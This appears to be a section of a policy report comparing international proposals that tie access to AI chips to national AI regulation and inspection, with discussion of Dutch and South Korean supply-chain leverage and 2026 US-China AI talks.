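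### Certifying countries

Several other proposals would reward good regulation with access to chips. They differ mainly in how closely outsiders would examine what happens inside a country.

| Proposal | What a government must do | Who checks | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard and track its chips | An international agency | Imports of advanced chips in large quantities |
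| Trager and co-authors | License large training runs, AI companies and data centres | An international body that certifies countries | Chips, and foreign markets for products that use its AI |
| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members | Agency experts, other members and their intelligence services | Frontier hardware and software |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, declare nearly all AI chips and restrict research | International inspectors, with separate American and Chinese checks | Chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions or disruption of its AI projects |

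Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international organisation certify countries, while each country's regulator oversees its companies. In one version, the regulator would license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These thresholds are reasonably consistent, since 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

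The model comes partly from aviation. China's civil aviation law, for example, recognises foreign certificates of airworthiness if they were issued under requirements that meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's minimum standards. An airline from a country with poor standards therefore risks having its aircraft's certificates refused, whether or not anyone decides to punish its government.

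Trager and colleagues would strengthen this effect by requiring every certified country to write trade restrictions against uncertified ones into its own law. Refusing to trade would then be the default, and a government would have to change the rules to make an exception. For a supplier that doubts its own resolve, this is the most useful idea in the proposal. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter agreement would be harder to start, and that if an important market left, others might follow.

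The proposed ban on chip exports would be much easier to enforce than the proposed ban on imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they can't tell whether AI from an uncertified country helped to design a washing machine. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Letting domestic regulators deal with companies protects trade secrets, because foreign officials do not need to enter the laboratories, but the international body then learns mostly what the regulator tells it. The body could borrow a method from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and assesses both whether a country has passed the right laws and whether it achieves 11 specified outcomes in practice. The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds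 for its army or intelligence services, so a country could be certified while its army trained a model that no outsider had examined. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and military agreements to take longer.

### Sharing benefits with members that might leave

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes an organisation of governments that would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of frontier AI with poorer members, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. Inspections by the organisation's experts, reviews by other members and national intelligence would help to find breaches. A government that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

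The benefits give governments a reason to accept inspections, but providing them can leave the supplier with less to withdraw. O'Keefe warns that a member might collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. Renting out computing power would be safer than giving chips away, because the provider could close the account. Gomes considers getting countries to adopt such controls a bigger obstacle than the technology. He suggests using development banks to subsidise monitored chips for public services such as health systems. That would make joining more attractive, but the chips would still be in the country if its government later changed its mind.

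O'Keefe also admits that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own models, or depends on one national champion, has a reason to overlook violations.

### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

The strictest proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who drafted an agreement to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead it. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, a limit about one-twentieth of the computation used for GPT-4, and further training of existing models could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. The controls on chips would work roughly as follows:

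1. Within 120 days, each government finds every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, moves it to a declared site if necessary, and registers its chips.
2. Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. If they can't monitor a factory, it stops making AI chips.
3. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP hands over the code and data for review and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
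4. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner switches it off.

The size of the permitted clusters follows from the training limits. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the size limit could do a small run unnoticed, but a forbidden run would take too long to be attractive.

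The draft makes chip supply a reward for membership. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, and non-members would normally get none. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from an Executive Council, which would initially consist of only the United States and China and decide by consensus. Taken literally, the draft would let China veto the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to South Korea, which the Dutch and South Korean governments might find hard to accept.

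Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty that China had joined. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. TSMC's factories could come under a similar arrangement.

With so many inspectors, a government would find it much harder to hide a large training run than under the other proposals. The draft also restricts research, because better training methods would weaken its limits every year, as they would weaken a holding cap. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors can't visit everyone who owns one chip. The research restrictions are harder to enforce, because researchers can test some ideas on small computers or work them out on paper. To find a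 breach, governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, much as they would for a promise about purpose.

Punishing one of the two leading members would also be difficult. China could not make the United States comply by withholding AI chips, and the council would need the United States' consent for many decisions against it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government yet has the political will to join. They propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures.

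*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a less intrusive alternative, in which a body under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would set a quota of chips for each buyer and leave enforcement to national governments. Suppliers could apply the quotas before delivery, but they would still need inspectors to find out whether a buyer had other chips or was using its quota for forbidden training.

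### What the Netherlands could demand alone

Most of these plans need many governments to take part. A single country that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain could act sooner, but it would have to choose a commitment that it could check from its position in that chain.

Suppose the Dutch government announced that ASML would stop selling EUV machines to TSMC if anyone used TSMC's chips for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither ASML nor TSMC would know about such a run. To apply the condition, the Dutch government would need Nvidia and other designers to report who had bought the chips, and inspectors in the buyers' data centres to report how the buyers were using them. The penalty would also harm TSMC and all its other customers.

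A narrower demand would suit the Netherlands better. It could sell new EUV machines only for factories that admit inspectors to count the AI chips they make. The evidence would be in the same building as the machines, a refusal would be obvious, and the Dutch could respond by withholding the next machine. Inspections would give other governments the independent count of new chips they would need for a registry or a cap, though they would not reveal what the chips computed.

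Even if the Netherlands alone set a condition on the supply of ASML's EUV machines, the United States and Germany could interfere if they disliked it, because the machines depend on light sources made in San Diego and mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The United States would probably object most to a condition that exposed American companies, the largest users of advanced chips, to foreign inspectors.

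South Korea might have better leverage, because every new AI chip needs its own high-bandwidth memory, while a lithography machine works for many years. If a chip designer refused to report its sales, South Korea could delay the memory for that designer's chips without stopping production of other designers' chips. But the government would still depend on the designer's records, and SK Hynix and Samsung would lose sales to Micron if the designer could switch suppliers.

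### Coalitions and talks in 2026

Some of the countries that Belfield's agreement would need already belong to Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition led by the United States. It had 24 members by late June 2026, including Japan and South Korea, according to Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Netherlands joined that month, but Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, noted continuing tension over the MATCH Act, a US bill to restrict ASML's sales to China.

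Pax Silica does not commit its members to withholding chips from anyone over AI safety. Tao reports that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, and France has been openly sceptical of it. The coalition aims to strengthen members' supply chains against competition from China. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, likewise want the United States to rally its partners, but to keep chipmaking machines from helping China's military. Such a group could later adopt safety conditions, since it would already bring the right governments together.

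According to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), a draft American letter in August warned 35 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or a related AI statement that they could not also join China's AI framework. Joining a rival framework is a public act, so Washington could easily detect a breach and identify the government responsible. But the demand covers only a country's alliances, so a member could comply while allowing any kind of AI training at home.

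The United States and China have also held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations may be a useful setting for these talks because trade officials could offer chips in exchange for inspections, though nothing public suggests that they have.

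Trump and Xi then met in Washington, where they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Bessent said the next round of talks, planned for November, would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

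EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel could be valuable in an emergency, but keeping a promise to use it depends on goodwill. If a Chinese or American model caused an incident that stayed secret, the other side would receive no warning and might never learn that it should have. A right to inspect a data centre after a suspicious event would be easier to enforce, but the two governments have not announced one.

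Any plan to link such a right to chips would also have to account for China's leverage. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News. If the United States withheld chips over a broken promise, China could withhold rare earths in return, and American officials would have to decide whether enforcing the promise was worth a shortage.
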